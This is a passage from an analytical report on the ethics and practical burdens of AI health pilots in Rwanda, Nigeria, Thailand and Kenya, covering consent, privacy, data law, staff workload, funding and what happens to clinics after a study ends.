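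Better explanations do help participants understand a study. Afolabi, McGrath and colleagues (2015), in *A multimedia consent tool for research participants in the Gambia*, randomly assigned 311 adults who were eligible for a malaria trial to a video or the usual spoken explanation. Actors in the video showed what would happen, and a narrator explained it in the participant's language. The median score on a test of understanding was 64% with the video and 40% without it. The video took 19 minutes, while the usual explanation took 30 to 35.

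The video also changed how people thought about leaving early. In later group discussions, most people who had been given the spoken explanation felt it was morally wrong to stop before the end, while most who had seen the video said they were free to go. One person who saw the video had previously assumed that "our doctors will be angry" with anyone who left early. That fear is to be expected when a carer asks for consent, and the video seems to have reduced it.

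A short film on the worker's phone would suit the Rwandan study well. Every patient would hear the same explanation, including the parts a busy worker might skip, and could then ask the worker questions. The film would not be enough alone, since the Gambian participants still missed about a third of the marks. The worker could also ask the patient to say in their own words what would happen to the recording, and explain again if the answer was wrong. In Lesotho, Gerber and colleagues screen the signed forms every week for missing signatures and other errors. This is useful, but it cannot show whether anyone understood the form.

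Researchers are also commonly advised to talk to the wider community beforehand, so that people have time to think and ask questions when they are not ill. But *The One Who Chases You Away Does Not Tell You Go*, a study of consent in coastal Kenya, warns that such engagement can also make people feel obliged to take part. Menon and colleagues report that they did not involve patients or the public in the design or conduct of their study. They could have learned from even a few conversations with villagers whether people would object to being recorded, or only to being asked by their own health worker.

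### What a recording reveals

A recording captures everything said near the phone, not just what the health worker would choose to write in a clinic note. In a village home, that may include the words of a husband, a child or a visiting neighbour. A patient might also mention a sister's HIV infection or a violent partner, and the patient's signed consent doesn't cover those people. The worker could ask everyone present for consent before starting and pause the recording when someone walks in. A patient who says more than intended should also be able to have that part of the recording deleted.

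Recording may make some patients say less. In *Measuring community engagement and trust in community health workers*, a survey that included 635 Rwandans, about half had a community health worker of the other sex. Talking about a genital infection with a health worker of the other sex is already difficult, and a phone recording every word could make it harder. If patients hold back, they may get worse care that day, so the study would be slightly riskier than the term "observational study" suggests.

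Audio is also hard to anonymise. Menon and colleagues say they remove identifying information when they collect the data and label each consultation with a study number. But the recordings still contain the speakers' voices, and people often use each other's names when they talk. Kinyarwanda-speaking researchers will listen to about 160 of the recordings to check the transcripts, and might recognise a speaker. Software can also match a voice to another recording of the same person. A transcript without names is much safer, though neighbours might still recognise someone from the details, as they might with the cases in the earlier Rwandan study.

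The simplest protection would be to delete the audio once the researchers had checked the transcripts. The main text gives no date for deletion, though it promises encryption, restricted access and no use of the data beyond the study. Mateen seemed to expect broader use when he said in PATH's launch statement that the trial would produce "critical data assets" for a product, but he may only have meant the results. Recordings of medical conversations in Kinyarwanda would be valuable to anyone building speech recognition, and patients should be told whether theirs might be used that way.

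### GPT-4 and Rwandan data law

Keeping the recordings in Kigali gives Rwanda more control over them than the Lesotho study gave its hosts, since Gerber and colleagues store their data at a hospital in Switzerland. That control may not extend to the transcripts. Menon and colleagues write that they will not share data with outside AI developers and that all analysis will take place in a secure environment, but they name GPT-4 as the model. OpenAI has never released GPT-4 for others to run on their own computers, so the Kigali server cannot run it.

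The study may have used Microsoft's cloud service, which offers OpenAI's models and promises customers that OpenAI will not see their text. That would fit the protocol's wording, but patients' words would still go to an American company's computers, perhaps outside Rwanda. Xiaoxuan Liu, one of the two senior authors, declares employment at Microsoft. Nothing in the article indicates that Microsoft had any part in the study, but this is one more reason to say who processes the transcripts.

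Rwanda's law on personal data and privacy dates from October 2021, and organisations had two years to comply. It treats health information as sensitive, so researchers need the person's consent or another legal basis to use it. They must register with the National Cyber Security Authority and tell people whether their data will leave the country and who will receive it. An organisation may store personal data abroad only if its registration certificate allows this. It may transfer data abroad if it shows the Authority that it has suitable safeguards and gets permission, or on certain other grounds, such as the person's consent.

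These rules don't cover properly anonymous text. The researchers link each transcript to a study number and to later visits, so somebody in the project can presumably trace it back to the patient, although the researchers could argue that removing the names makes it anonymous. It would be safer to treat the transcripts as personal data, obtain the Authority's permission and name the company on the consent form. A sentence such as "A computer program owned by a foreign company will read a written version of this conversation, with your name removed" would be enough.

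The researchers could also avoid the transfer by running an openly available model in Kigali. In the benchmark figures they cite, the best such model, DeepSeek R1, agreed with medical experts in 83.8% of cases, compared with 91.2% for OpenAI's GPT-4o. That gap might justify sending data abroad if the model were advising on treatment, but it is a weaker reason when nobody will act on the advice. But the health ministry would learn less about the product it might eventually buy if the researchers tested a weaker model.

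### The workers' extra tasks

| Stage | What the study adds to the worker's job |
|---|---|
| Before the first patient | Attend a consent meeting and training, with practice runs |
| Before each visit | Check whether the patient is eligible, explain the study and obtain signatures |
| During the visit | Record the conversation |
| Straight after | Take the patient through a questionnaire about being recorded |
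| Day 5 | Complete a study form at the usual follow-up |
| Day 14 | Follow up again if the patient has not fully recovered |
| After a referral | Photograph and upload the health facility's reply |
| At the end | Answer a survey and, for 32 to 48 workers, join a group discussion |

Staff may also phone workers about missing details and prompt them to complete missed follow-ups. If all this takes an hour per patient, ten patients add ten hours of work, on top of the training. The protocol's main text mentions no payment for this work, though the workers may still have been paid. In the earlier Rwandan study, workers received travel costs and phones but no pay for their time.

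How workers are paid affects patients' consent as well as fairness to the workers. An unpaid worker has a reason to hurry through the consent explanation, and a worker paid for each recording would have a reason to press patients to agree. A flat payment that covered the time spent on patients who refused would avoid both problems.

The workers are research subjects too, since doctors will judge whether their referrals were right. The team chose them at random from lists of eligible workers, and research assistants phoned them. This makes it easier to refuse than when the head of the national programme recommended people. But the assistants then asked for consent at local health centres, which supervise community health workers. The Rwanda Biomedical Centre, which runs the programme, helped to draw up the lists, and two of its staff are co-authors. The main text does not say whether the Centre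 can see an individual worker's results. Workers should have a written promise that it cannot, particularly because the doctors will judge their referrals without seeing the patients.

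## Hospitals in Nigeria and clinics in Thailand: the extra work of a pilot

The Rwandan recording study may add about ten hours to each community health worker's workload. In a crowded hospital or clinic, a pilot's extra work also takes staff away from patients who never joined the study. Two research teams have described this burden, one that ran a trial of AI heart screening in Nigeria and one that observed nurses in Thailand using Google's AI to look for diabetic eye disease.

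### Heart screening in six Nigerian hospitals

Peripartum cardiomyopathy weakens a woman's heart late in pregnancy or in the months after birth. Doctors often miss it because its symptoms resemble the normal effects of pregnancy. Nigeria has the highest reported rate in the world, with about one case per 96 births in the north.

The SPEC-AI Nigeria trial tested whether AI could help doctors find these women. It enrolled 1,232 women who were pregnant or had recently given birth, at six teaching hospitals between August 2022 and September 2023, according to *Artificial intelligence guided screening for cardiomyopathies in an obstetric population* (Adedinsewo, Morales-Lara and colleagues, 2024). The Mayo Clinic, an American hospital group, ran the trial with Nigerian doctors and provided much of the money.

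Every woman had an electrocardiogram. For half of them, staff also used a digital stethoscope that records the heart's electrical signal and sounds. Each recording took 15 seconds, and an AI model immediately reported whether the heart looked weak. Women in this group then had an echocardiogram, an ultrasound scan of the heart, regardless of the AI result. Women in the comparison group had one only if their doctor ordered it.

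The stethoscope correctly flagged a weak heart in 24 of 587 women (4.1%), while ordinary care found one in 12 of 608 (2.0%). The odds ratio was 2.12 (95% confidence interval 1.05 to 4.27). Hospitals would have to screen about 47 women with the stethoscope to find one more case than ordinary care would. AI analysis of the standard electrocardiogram found 20 cases, which was not a statistically significant improvement.

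The stethoscope accounts for only part of the doubling, because the trial also guaranteed a scan to every woman in the screening group. In ordinary care, a doctor may suspect heart disease in a patient who cannot pay for a scan or come back for one. A hospital that bought the stethoscope without making scans affordable would probably find fewer women with heart disease than the trial did.

Twelve women in the screening group died, compared with three in the comparison group. The difference is statistically significant, but screening probably did not cause it. Heart disease killed five women in the screening group and three in the comparison group, so most of the excess came from kidney failure, infections and unknown causes. Adedinsewo and colleagues suggest that staff heard about more of the deaths in the screening group because they had more contact with those women. Nigeria has no national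 death register, so staff relied on hospital files and phone calls. One woman's relatives said in several calls that she was well but out of town. When the study closed, her husband revealed that she had died five months earlier.

That explanation is plausible, but nobody can now confirm it. The trial had no independent safety board because the researchers considered the risk minimal. A board might have noticed the imbalance early enough to ask for closer follow-up of the comparison group, which would have taken still more staff time.

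Ethics committees at the Mayo Clinic and at all six hospitals approved the trial. The Mayo Clinic's approval meant that the trial was reviewed in the sponsor's country, which neither Nairobi study reported. The researchers do not say how long the seven approvals took. Women gave written or oral consent, depending on what the local committee allowed.

The Mayo Clinic has licensed the AI to two companies and may profit from it. The stethoscope's software is now on sale in the United States, according to Mayo Clinic's *Artificial intelligence (AI)-enabled digital stethoscope can help diagnose peripartum cardiomyopathy*. A later study of the electrocardiogram software, *Validating ECG-Based Artificial Intelligence Models for Cardiomyopathy Detection in Obstetric Patients*, covered 1,820 women in four countries, including Nigeria. The newer of the two models tested did well overall, but the share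 of cases it detected differed between sites.

### Power cuts, paper files and busy cardiologists

After the trial, the investigators from all six hospitals met to discuss what had gone wrong, and Adedinsewo, Onietan and colleagues (2025) published the result in *Contextual challenges in implementing artificial intelligence for healthcare in low-resource environments*. The hospitals had 27 cardiologists and 77 obstetricians between them, and each doctor saw an average of 20 to 40 patients a day in clinic alone. Only the Lagos hospital used sonographers, technicians who perform ultrasound scans. Elsewhere, cardiologists and trainee doctors did the scans, and closed their clinics on some days to make time.

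Power cuts often forced staff to rebook scans, and some women dropped out. Many hospitals had generators but hesitated to connect medical equipment to them because the unsteady voltage damages it. Two of the trial's electrocardiogram machines broke down anyway. Others produced distorted traces until staff ran them on batteries or moved them away from the ultrasound machine.

Hospitals bought mobile Wi-Fi hotspots to keep the study software working. Most still used paper records, and finding one patient's file could take several minutes. The apps that operate the stethoscope and a portable electrocardiogram were not available in Nigerian app stores when the trial began, so the team bought tablets in the United States and installed the apps there. When devices failed, the manufacturers' local teams could not repair or replace them.

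The two northern hospitals also needed female staff for the trial. Many patients there wear coverings for religious reasons, so a woman had to perform any test that required undressing or be present as a chaperone. Where a hospital lacked female staff, the team brought in nurses or hired female research assistants and taught them to record electrocardiograms. This was a sensible use of research money because it made the trial acceptable to patients and reduced the doctors' workload.

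Neither article mentions extra pay for hospital staff or strikes, although Nigeria's resident doctors stopped work for more than two weeks in July and August 2023, while the trial was still enrolling. The trial report acknowledges 25 research staff by name, ten of them at the Ibadan hospital and two in Lagos, so dedicated staff apparently did part of the work. It does not state how many received a salary from the study.

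The articles do not mention travel money for patients either. Long journeys were a particular problem for women at two of the hospitals, and from 2023 an economic crisis made it harder for Nigerians to afford care. The researchers tried to combine follow-up with appointments the women already had, and at some sites staff travelled to the women's homes instead. Only 61% of women completed a second study visit, partly because many had joined late in pregnancy or after giving birth. Other researchers in Nigeria do pay for travel. A child health study run from the Ibadan hospital offers participants their transport costs and a small gift such as soap, according to its entry in the ISRCTN trial registry.

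### From two scans a week to ten a day

Of the trial's extra tasks, the echocardiogram required the most skill. Assuming each scan took half an hour, the 587 scans took about 290 hours, or about 50 minutes a week at each of the six hospitals over 58 weeks of enrolment. The load was manageable because a typical hospital enrolled three or four women a week.

About 230 of those hours went to scanning women whom the AI had not flagged. These scans seem a good use of specialists' time, because without them the researchers could not have known how many cases the AI missed. At the first visit it missed only one of 23 among women with usable recordings, which is the best evidence that a negative result is reliable.

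Routine screening would take much more of a cardiologist's time. At the first visit, the stethoscope flagged 122 of 580 women, and 100 of them had normal hearts. A hospital that screened 50 women a day would therefore send ten or eleven for scans, which would take a cardiologist about five hours. Using only the most accurate of the three recording positions would reduce the number of scans to about six a day, but the hospital would then catch 87% of cases instead of 96%.

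Few hospitals could hire another cardiologist for this, because in 2023 Nigeria had only about 450 for more than 200 million people. Adedinsewo and colleagues (2025) suggest that less specialised staff could take the scans with AI guidance and send them to a cardiologist elsewhere. That might work, but those staff would still need time to take the scans.

### Why Thai nurses steered patients away

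Diabetes can damage the retina, but treatment can often prevent blindness if doctors find the damage early. *Deep learning versus human graders for classifying diabetic retinopathy severity* reports that Thailand had 1,500 eye doctors, including 200 retinal specialists, for about 4.5 million patients with diabetes. Half of these doctors worked in Bangkok, while most patients lived 100 km or more from the provincial hospitals where eye doctors usually practise.

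In the existing screening programme, nurses photographed patients' eyes and emailed the pictures to a specialist, often several weeks' worth at a time. The specialist typically took another week or two to reply, according to *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics* (Beede, Baylor and colleagues, 2020). The researchers, most of them at Google, visited 11 clinics over eight months to see how nurses used an AI system that was supposed to give a result within ten minutes. Nurses hoped to learn from the system and to prove their own readings to doctors, who, one nurse said, "don't believe us."

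The AI was trained on high-quality photographs and rejected images that fell below a set standard. *Google's medical AI was super accurate in a lab*, a 2020 article in *MIT Technology Review*, reports that the AI rejected more than a fifth of the images. Nurses were photographing dozens of patients an hour, often in poor light. They sometimes spent time retaking or editing a rejected picture without success. The system also had to upload every image, and several clinics had slow internet connections. One nurse said patients had been waiting since 6 a.m. and staff had screened only ten in the first two hours.

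At first, the study referred every patient with a rejected image to an eye specialist, which meant a visit to another clinic on another day. A nurse who saw no sign of disease might have to tell a patient to miss work and travel a long way because a photograph was too dark. Some nurses discouraged patients from taking part because they worried about the time, cost and travel, according to NZ Optics' *Adding a human perspective to AI*.

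The nurses were right that the journey was a serious burden for participants, and patients should have heard about it before they consented. But discouraging patients also took a choice away from them. Someone with advanced disease might have accepted the risk of an unnecessary trip to get a same-day result. Discouraging patients could also bias the study. If nurses mainly discouraged people who were poor or lived far away, the results would describe patients for whom a referral was relatively easy.

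The research team responded well. Beede (2020) explains in *Healthcare AI systems that put people at the center* that eye specialists began to review rejected images together with the patient's records before deciding on a referral. This added a few minutes of desk work for the specialists, a much smaller burden than a lost day for a patient.

Google tested the system's accuracy at the same time. *Real time diabetic retinopathy screening by deep learning*, by Ruamviboonsuk and colleagues, covers 7,651 patients screened at Thai primary care sites between December 2018 and March 2020. The system was 94.7% accurate for sight-threatening disease. But retinal specialists also read every image as a safety measure, so the study could not yet reduce their workload.

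That study referred 2,412 patients (31.5%) because of eye disease, poor eyesight or unreadable images. Thailand's minimum wage was then roughly US$10 a day. Assuming fares averaged another US$10, a fund covering a day's wages and travel for everyone referred would have cost about US$48,000, or US$6 per patient screened. Such a fund would have given nurses much less reason to keep poorer patients out.

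The programme has since moved from research towards wider use. In October 2024, Google announced that it had licensed the model to three companies in India and Thailand, which aim to give patients six million free screenings over ten years. Perceptra, the Thai partner, is to support about one million of them, according to Wang (2025), in *Google and Perceptra partner for 1 million AI screenings for diabetic retinopathy*. That would be 100,000 a year, enough for fewer than 2% of Thailand's six million diabetic adults. The health ministry has its own plans, and its Department of Medical Services has registered a study of AI eye screening, *Expansion of Integrated AI Solution for Diabetic Retinopathy Screening in Thailand*. Newer software may reject fewer images, but patients who need treatment will still have to reach an eye doctor.

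### What 15 minutes per patient costs a clinic

Small additions to each visit can take up much of a clinic's day. ICTworks, a website about technology in international development, cites a *Lancet Primary Care* article that describes a rural nurse seeing more than 70 patients a day. If the nurse sees 70 in eight hours, each gets just under seven minutes.

Suppose ten of those patients join a pilot in which AI reads photographs of their eyes. The share of patients who need repeat photographs is based on the rejection rate in Thailand, and the other figures below are assumptions.

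| Extra task | Minutes per participant | Minutes per day |
|---|---|---|
| Explain the study and obtain consent | 10 | 100 |
| Fill in study forms | 4 | 40 |
| Retake photographs (5 minutes for one participant in five) | 1 | 10 |
| Total | 15 | 150 |

The pilot takes two and a half hours a day, enough time for the nurse to see about 22 other patients. To avoid turning anyone away, the nurse could shorten every ordinary visit from 6.9 minutes to 4.7, or work until the evening. Over 12 five-day weeks, the pilot would enrol 600 people and take 150 hours of the nurse's time.

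The AI could not make up for this extra work by working faster. It would have to save 15 minutes per participant, more than twice the length of the visit. But consent and study forms account for 14 of those minutes, and most of that work ends with the pilot. A clinic manager who judged the tool by how tired the nurses were during the study would be too pessimistic.

Staff would still have to retake some photographs, and the Thai rate may be optimistic. In an American study reported by MDedge, a medical news site, 42.5% of retinal photographs taken by medical assistants in primary care were unusable, compared with 14.5% in specialty clinics that used a trained photographer. The patients and equipment may also have differed, but a day of camera training seems worth trying before a pilot starts.

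### Whose time the AI saves

AI can save image graders a lot of time. In Scotland, an AI system could have reduced manual grading to about 44% of screening episodes, according to Retinal Physician's *AI screening for diabetic retinopathy*. Singapore uses a similar system nationally, and economists estimated that it would cut screening costs by 20%. These figures come from old records and a model, so actual savings may differ. They also mostly concern specialist graders. The nurse must still position the patient and take the photograph, and may have to explain the result immediately instead of weeks later.

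Some nurses do benefit. Beede told *MIT Technology Review* about one in Thailand who had screened 1,000 patients on her own and was "unstoppable" with the tool. Patients also benefit when a quick result spares them another visit. Even the same tool can affect consultation times differently. At Penda's clinics in Kenya, consultations were longer with AI advice in the first study, but in the second they were the same length with or without it.

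PATH's *AI and Public Health* (2026), a report on expert discussions held with the OECD, gives examples of tools that made work harder. Health workers were frustrated by a tuberculosis test that required repeated recordings of a cough, and by systems that used one laptop to capture an image and another to interpret it. Some language models labelled every case high-risk, which overwhelmed community health workers who had no clear way to act on the warnings. X-ray software that ran in the background was more popular. These examples come from speakers' experiences rather than measurements, but they fit what happened in Thailand. A tool that uses information staff already collect is less likely to slow them down than one that needs a new picture or recording.

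Better evidence is scarce because researchers seldom report the work involved. *Artificial intelligence in cardiovascular care*, a review of randomised trials, found that trial reports rarely described how much training clinicians needed or how the tool fitted into existing work. Unusually, SPEC-AI's investigators published an article about such problems, but they did not report minutes per patient. Future trials should time each job separately, because an average across the health system could hide that specialists saved a lot of time while nurses lost some.

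### Ways to cover the hours

A funder can pay for a pilot's extra work in several ways, but most of them leave part of the cost to someone else.

| Arrangement | What the funder pays for | Who still bears a cost |
|---|---|---|
| Research assistants | Consent, study forms and follow-up calls | Clinicians, who still do the clinical tasks |
| Paid overtime | Extra hours for existing staff | Staff, who lose rest, and patients if tired staff make mistakes |
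| Replacement staff | Someone to cover ordinary duties | Another clinic, if the replacement leaves a job there |
| Money for the department | Equipment, supplies or shared staff costs | Individuals who did the work and may receive nothing |
| No cover | Nothing | Staff and the patients who wait |

Research assistants are usually the best choice. In the example above, they could handle 140 of the 150 minutes of work, leaving the nurse only the repeat photographs. Assuming a wage of US$3 an hour, one full-time assistant for 12 weeks would cost US$1,440, or US$2.40 per participant. Patients would also find it easier to refuse consent to an assistant who isn't their carer. But a foreign-funded project can offer better wages than a public clinic. If it recruits the clinic's nurses as assistants, it will worsen the shortage it was trying to avoid, so it should hire people without clinical jobs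 where the tasks allow.

Overtime suits work that can wait until patients have gone home, such as entering data or reviewing cases. It doesn't help much with consent, which staff have to obtain while the patient is there. Staff must also be free to decline overtime, because a nurse with children may not want to work evenings even for reasonable pay.

Replacement staff are better for clinical tasks if qualified people are available. Some African countries have unemployed nurses because the government cannot afford to hire them, and a pilot could employ them without taking staff from another clinic. Nigerian cardiologists are too scarce for this to work. When specialists are scarce, extra money will not buy more of their time, so the study has to enrol patients more slowly or ask less of the specialists.

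Money for the department can still be useful after the study ends. Two of the SPEC-AI hospitals got their standard echocardiogram machines through donations or research grants. But a head of department who wants another machine has a reason to accept a study even if the nurses have no time for it. The agreement should state how much of the money will pay for staff time and which staff will receive it.

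Patients' travel needs its own budget, since none of these arrangements helps a patient referred to a hospital 100 km away. It should cover patients the AI refers by mistake as well as those who turn out to be ill. Otherwise a sponsor saves money by testing a less accurate tool and leaving patients to pay for its errors.

An ethics committee could ask for an estimate of the hours each job will take before it approves a pilot. Committees mainly consider risks to participants, and the 22 patients in the example who lose their turn are not participants. The estimate will often be wrong, but the team can time the work for the first 20 participants and compare it with the estimate. If the nurse is falling behind, the study can enrol five people a day instead of ten until more help arrives.

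## Horizon1000 and earlier pilots: what is owed when a study ends

When a pilot's funding ends, a clinic may lose the tool along with the extra staff. The same could happen on a large scale with Horizon1000, a programme that the Gates Foundation and OpenAI announced in January 2026. The partners committed US$50 million to bring AI tools to 1,000 African primary care clinics and the communities around them by 2028. Neither partner said in its announcement who will pay after that.

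### What Horizon1000 has promised

The programme starts in Rwanda, with Kenya, South Africa and Nigeria to follow, according to *Low-resource nations may leapfrog wealthier ones in using AI for health* (Jerving, 2026). The US$50 million consists of money, technology and technical support, but OpenAI's *Horizon 1000* (2026) does not give the share of each. The shares matter because a clinic could spend cash on whatever it needs most, but could use credits only for OpenAI's models.

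The total comes to US$50,000 per clinic, and running the model would use little of that. Penda's average clinic sees about 23,000 patients a year, so it would spend about US$900 a year on the model at the Nairobi trial's cost of US$0.04 per patient. Most of the money would go to computers, internet connections, record software, training and repairs, and clinics will still need many of these after 2028.

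Progress is hard to judge. In late July, allAfrica's *What Major Projects Are Funded By Bill Gates in Rwanda?* (2026) still described a plan that would begin with a Rwandan pilot, and gave no number of clinics reached. The foundation has since grown more ambitious. In September it promised at least US$1 billion over two years for AI tools for health workers, farmers and teachers (Bishop, 2026, *Gates Foundation bets $1B on AI to boost global health*). Its chief executive, Mark Suzman, acknowledged that AI cannot make up for the billions that governments have cut from global health.

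The published case for Horizon1000 is based on need and cites no trial. In *Expanding access to health care through AI*, Gates (2026) writes that sub-Saharan Africa lacks nearly 6 million health workers and that Rwanda would need 180 years to close its gap at the current pace. But *Gates and OpenAI Team Up to Pilot AI Solutions* (Cullinan, 2026) reports that Rwanda's technology minister, Paula Ingabire, said at the launch that the country had almost reached its goal of quadrupling its health workforce in four years. The 180-year figure is presumably based on an older rate of hiring. Rwanda is still short of staff, but it can apparently reduce the shortage without AI.

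The Gates Foundation had also paid for the Nairobi trial of AI Consult, which found no clear effect on patients' recovery. Those results came out five months after Horizon1000 launched, and they would have been only a partial guide anyway, because Horizon1000 covers more than advice to clinicians. GeekWire lists patient intake, triage, follow-up and referral among the planned uses, and Gates also wants AI tools in people's homes, where patients have no clinician to question the AI's advice.

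Gates has a reasonable argument for moving quickly. At a meeting in Rwanda in July, he warned that health gaps would widen if AI came to Africa only after rich countries had benefited, according to allAfrica's *Bill Gates Urges Early AI Rollout in Africa to Narrow Health Gap* (2026). Poor countries have often waited years for new vaccines and medicines, but those products had usually been shown to work before the wait began. Nobody yet knows how much patients lose by waiting for AI advice in primary care.

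### A chance to find out

OpenAI promises to learn "openly" and to judge success by whether care improves for patients and health workers. Neither announcement describes a study design, an ethics review or what patients will be told. OpenAI calls the programme a pilot but also says it should help countries move to deployment. A ministry could therefore introduce the tools as an ordinary service, without seeking ethics approval or patients' consent.

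That would waste an unusual opportunity to measure hospital stays and deaths. Agweyu and colleagues report that the team considered extending the Nairobi trial to measure them, but decided against it because it would need far more patients. The 139,000 patients Mateen mentioned would be only 139 per Horizon1000 clinic, or just over two days' visits at Penda's pace.

Horizon1000 can't equip 1,000 clinics at once, so each government could draw lots to decide which go first and compare them with those still waiting. No clinic would lose its place in the programme. Somebody would have to follow up patients in both groups, and an ethics committee would have to decide what to tell the patients.

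According to Wellcome, a British charity, the EVAH programme pays for such studies of AI health tools and favours tools designed for places with few resources. In the call for proposals, J-PAL, a research network known for randomised trials of anti-poverty programmes, asks for evidence on workload, cost, fairness between groups, trust and health, including long-term health where possible. Horizon1000 could adopt the same list whether or not it applies for the money.

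### Why pilots stop

The UK's Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Office tests new technology in poorer countries through its Frontier Technologies programme. Researchers studied six of the programme's AI health pilots by reading project documents and interviewing people who had worked on them. They concluded that the main obstacles were institutional, including weak regulation, fragmented data systems and reliance on outsiders to build and maintain the tools. Gaps in regulation and ethical oversight made the teams more worried about using AI responsibly and led some to choose a different technical approach.

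Good relationships with decision-makers in the health system, both officials and clinicians, helped most. Teams that already had these relationships were more successful in developing their tools and expanding their use. This is plausible, but people who ran a pilot have an obvious reason to blame its surroundings rather than the product. Six projects are also too few to separate the effect of good contacts from that of a better tool.

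The programme's team has learned similar lessons from simpler software. Since 2016 it has supported four health chatbots in Peru, Kenya and Nigeria, according to the Frontier Technologies Hub (2025). One encouraged vaccination in Nigeria, and another gave advice on sexual and reproductive health in Kenya. The Hub's *From scripts to systems* concludes that chatbots succeed when they belong to a trusted service that refers people to a real person at the right time.

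Other pilots stop because nobody budgeted for the running costs. *From pilot to policy* (2026), an opinion article, describes how hospitals in Kenya and Rwanda struggled to afford subscriptions and data storage for AI tools after donors left, even though the tools detected tuberculosis well. The article doesn't give the number of hospitals affected. Rich countries have this problem too, and *Beyond the pilot phase* (Patil and Stavropoulou, 2026) studies what hinders AI companies in England's National Health Service once their pilot funding runs out.

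### Babyl and its British parent

Rwanda has already lost one large digital health service, Babyl. A subsidiary of the British company Babylon, it began working there in 2016 and let people consult a nurse or doctor by phone. It signed a ten-year partnership with the government in March 2020. In December 2021, when Babylon launched an AI triage tool in Rwanda, Babyl had 2.6 million registered patients and carried out up to 4,000 consultations a day.

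Babylon made a net loss of US$221 million in 2022. On 7 August 2023, the health minister met Babyl's managing director to draw up a contingency plan, according to The EastAfrican's *UK firm Babylon's woes impact Rwandan healthcare* (2023). A former employee told allAfrica that Babyl stopped operating around 7 September. The ministry had about a month to prepare for the loss of a service that was supposed to run until 2030. More than 600 people worked for Babyl, including doctors and nurses.

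ICTworks writes that when Babyl closed, a fifth of Rwandans lost access to digital health services overnight because of decisions in London boardrooms. A fifth of Rwandans had registered, but by August 2020 only about half of registered patients had used the service. Health centres also stayed open. ICTworks seems right about the cause, since nobody in Rwanda had decided to close Babyl.

*Digital Primary Health in Rwanda* (2026), a study of 192 patients, health workers and Babyl staff, puts more blame on dependence on donors and poor integration with the health system. The researchers finished their interviews in January 2023, months before the closure was announced, so their findings cannot explain its timing, but they do help explain why no local organisation took over. Babyl ran alongside the public system, whose staff had never learned to run it. Health centre staff could not see Babyl's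 consultation records, and patients sent to collect medicines often found them out of stock.

Rwanda seems to be spreading its risk across suppliers this time. Ingabire said the government was also talking to Anthropic, one of OpenAI's competitors, about AI for national health planning. Having two suppliers offers some protection, as long as the clinics can move their records and instructions from one to the other.

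### Post-trial access when the product is rented

Post-trial access means that study participants can keep using something that proved useful in the study. The duty to provide it matters most in research on drugs for chronic illnesses such as HIV, where patients who lose treatment may die. The Declaration of Helsinki requires sponsors and researchers to plan for this access before a trial begins, so that participants can receive any beneficial and reasonably safe treatment they still need afterwards. The sponsor, the health system or the government may provide it. An ethics committee must approve any exceptions, and participants must be told about the arrangements when they consent. The CIOMS guidelines extend the duty to the wider community.

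These rules don't fit decision-support software well. A patient with a sore throat needs the software's advice for one visit, so clinicians and future patients are the ones who lose out if it is withdrawn. The duty to the community therefore matters more than the duty to individual participants. Any duty to provide continued access also depends on the study finding a benefit. The Nairobi trial found no clear benefit to patients' health, so its sponsor probably owes nobody continued access to AI Consult. Penda can keep using the tool anyway because it helped build it.

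A successful trial would raise a harder problem, because clinics may not be able to keep using the tool that was tested. A drug's formula stays the same, and other companies can make it once the patent expires, but a clinic that uses an AI model over the internet is renting it, and the owner can change the price, replace the model or withdraw it. OpenAI tells developers that software built on its models may need occasional updates to keep working.

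OpenAI removed GPT-4o, the model used in both Nairobi studies, from ChatGPT in February 2026, although developers could still use it for the time being, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI is retiring GPT-4o and three other legacy models tomorrow* (2026). OpenAI has also set shutdown dates for several specialised versions of GPT-4o. Its *Deprecation notice* gave developers three to six months to move to newer models. The Nairobi results took longer than that to appear, so a company could announce and complete a model's retirement before clinics learned whether it worked.

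The replacement model will usually be better, but Penda wrote its instructions for GPT-4o, and another model might follow them differently. It could raise so many red alerts that clinicians stop reading them, or miss an emergency that the old model caught. Testing for this could be inexpensive because the trial's panel has already graded 1,000 red alerts. Running those patients' notes through a new model would cost about US$40 at the trial's rate, plus doctors' time to compare the answers.

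| What the supplier may change | Possible effect on a clinic | What the study agreement could require |
|---|---|---|
| Price | The clinic drops the tool or cuts other spending | A maximum price for several years after the study |
| Model version | Alerts change and new errors appear | A year's notice, and a test on past cases before the switch |
| Availability | The tool stops working | Records and instructions in a form that another supplier can use |
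| Ownership | A buyer or bankruptcy court decides what happens | A copy of the software that the clinic or ministry may run if the supplier fails |

Large companies may refuse such terms to a single clinic. A government about to let them into hundreds of clinics has more bargaining power, especially before it signs. It could also ask for a version that works with an open-weight model, which the ministry could keep as a backup. That version might give worse advice, but nobody could withdraw it.

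Penda and its software supplier, EasyClinic, offer a demonstration copy of AI Consult for up to three years after the trial's publication. At their published fees, this could cost US$18,700 in total. The offer is useful to researchers who want to verify the results, and the developers deserve credit for publishing the price. But they give no price for using the tool to treat patients, so a health ministry cannot tell from the trial report what adopting it would cost.

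### Who chose the question, and who keeps the data

Kenyan institutions had a substantial part in the Nairobi trial. Seven of its 15 authors list one as their workplace, including the first author, Agweyu, who wrote the first draft. But of the nine authors who conceived the study, only Agweyu and Korom worked at a Kenyan institution. PATH's Mateen alone obtained the funding, and whoever raises the money usually has a large say in the choice of research questions. Agweyu and colleagues do write that they designed the study with local researchers and clinicians, and a list of contributions can't record every conversation.

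*From pilot to policy* argues that governments tend to choose AI projects that match local needs when they pay for them, while donors may prefer other priorities. In Rwanda, Ingabire wanted better malaria diagnosis by community health workers, because malaria makes up about 70% of their cases, and better forecasts of which medicines would run out. The Nairobi trial provided little evidence on either, since few of its patients received malaria drugs. Its researchers were working in Kenya and owed Rwanda nothing, but the trial is among the best evidence available for a programme that starts in Rwanda.

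Trials also seldom test whether AI is the best use of the money. *Are global health commitments relevant in low-income countries?*, a critique of promises made at the 2026 Davos meeting, warns that spending on AI may divert money from staff and essential medicines. If a nurse costs US$4,000 a year, US$50,000 would pay for four nurses at a clinic for three years, although part of Horizon1000's budget is technology and could not be spent on nurses. A health ministry can still ask how AI compares with other uses of the money before it agrees to take over the costs.

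For now, PATH's research office and the Amref ethics committee share control of the trial's data. Once the notes become public, the material that Kenyan patients and clinicians supplied will be free to everyone, including OpenAI and its competitors, unlike the parts that software companies supplied.

Open access to the notes benefits Kenya because a university in Nairobi can use them to test a local tool without asking an American organisation. But it also means Kenya cannot charge companies for commercial use. Rwanda kept that option by controlling access to its own dataset.

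### Clinics that are easy to reach

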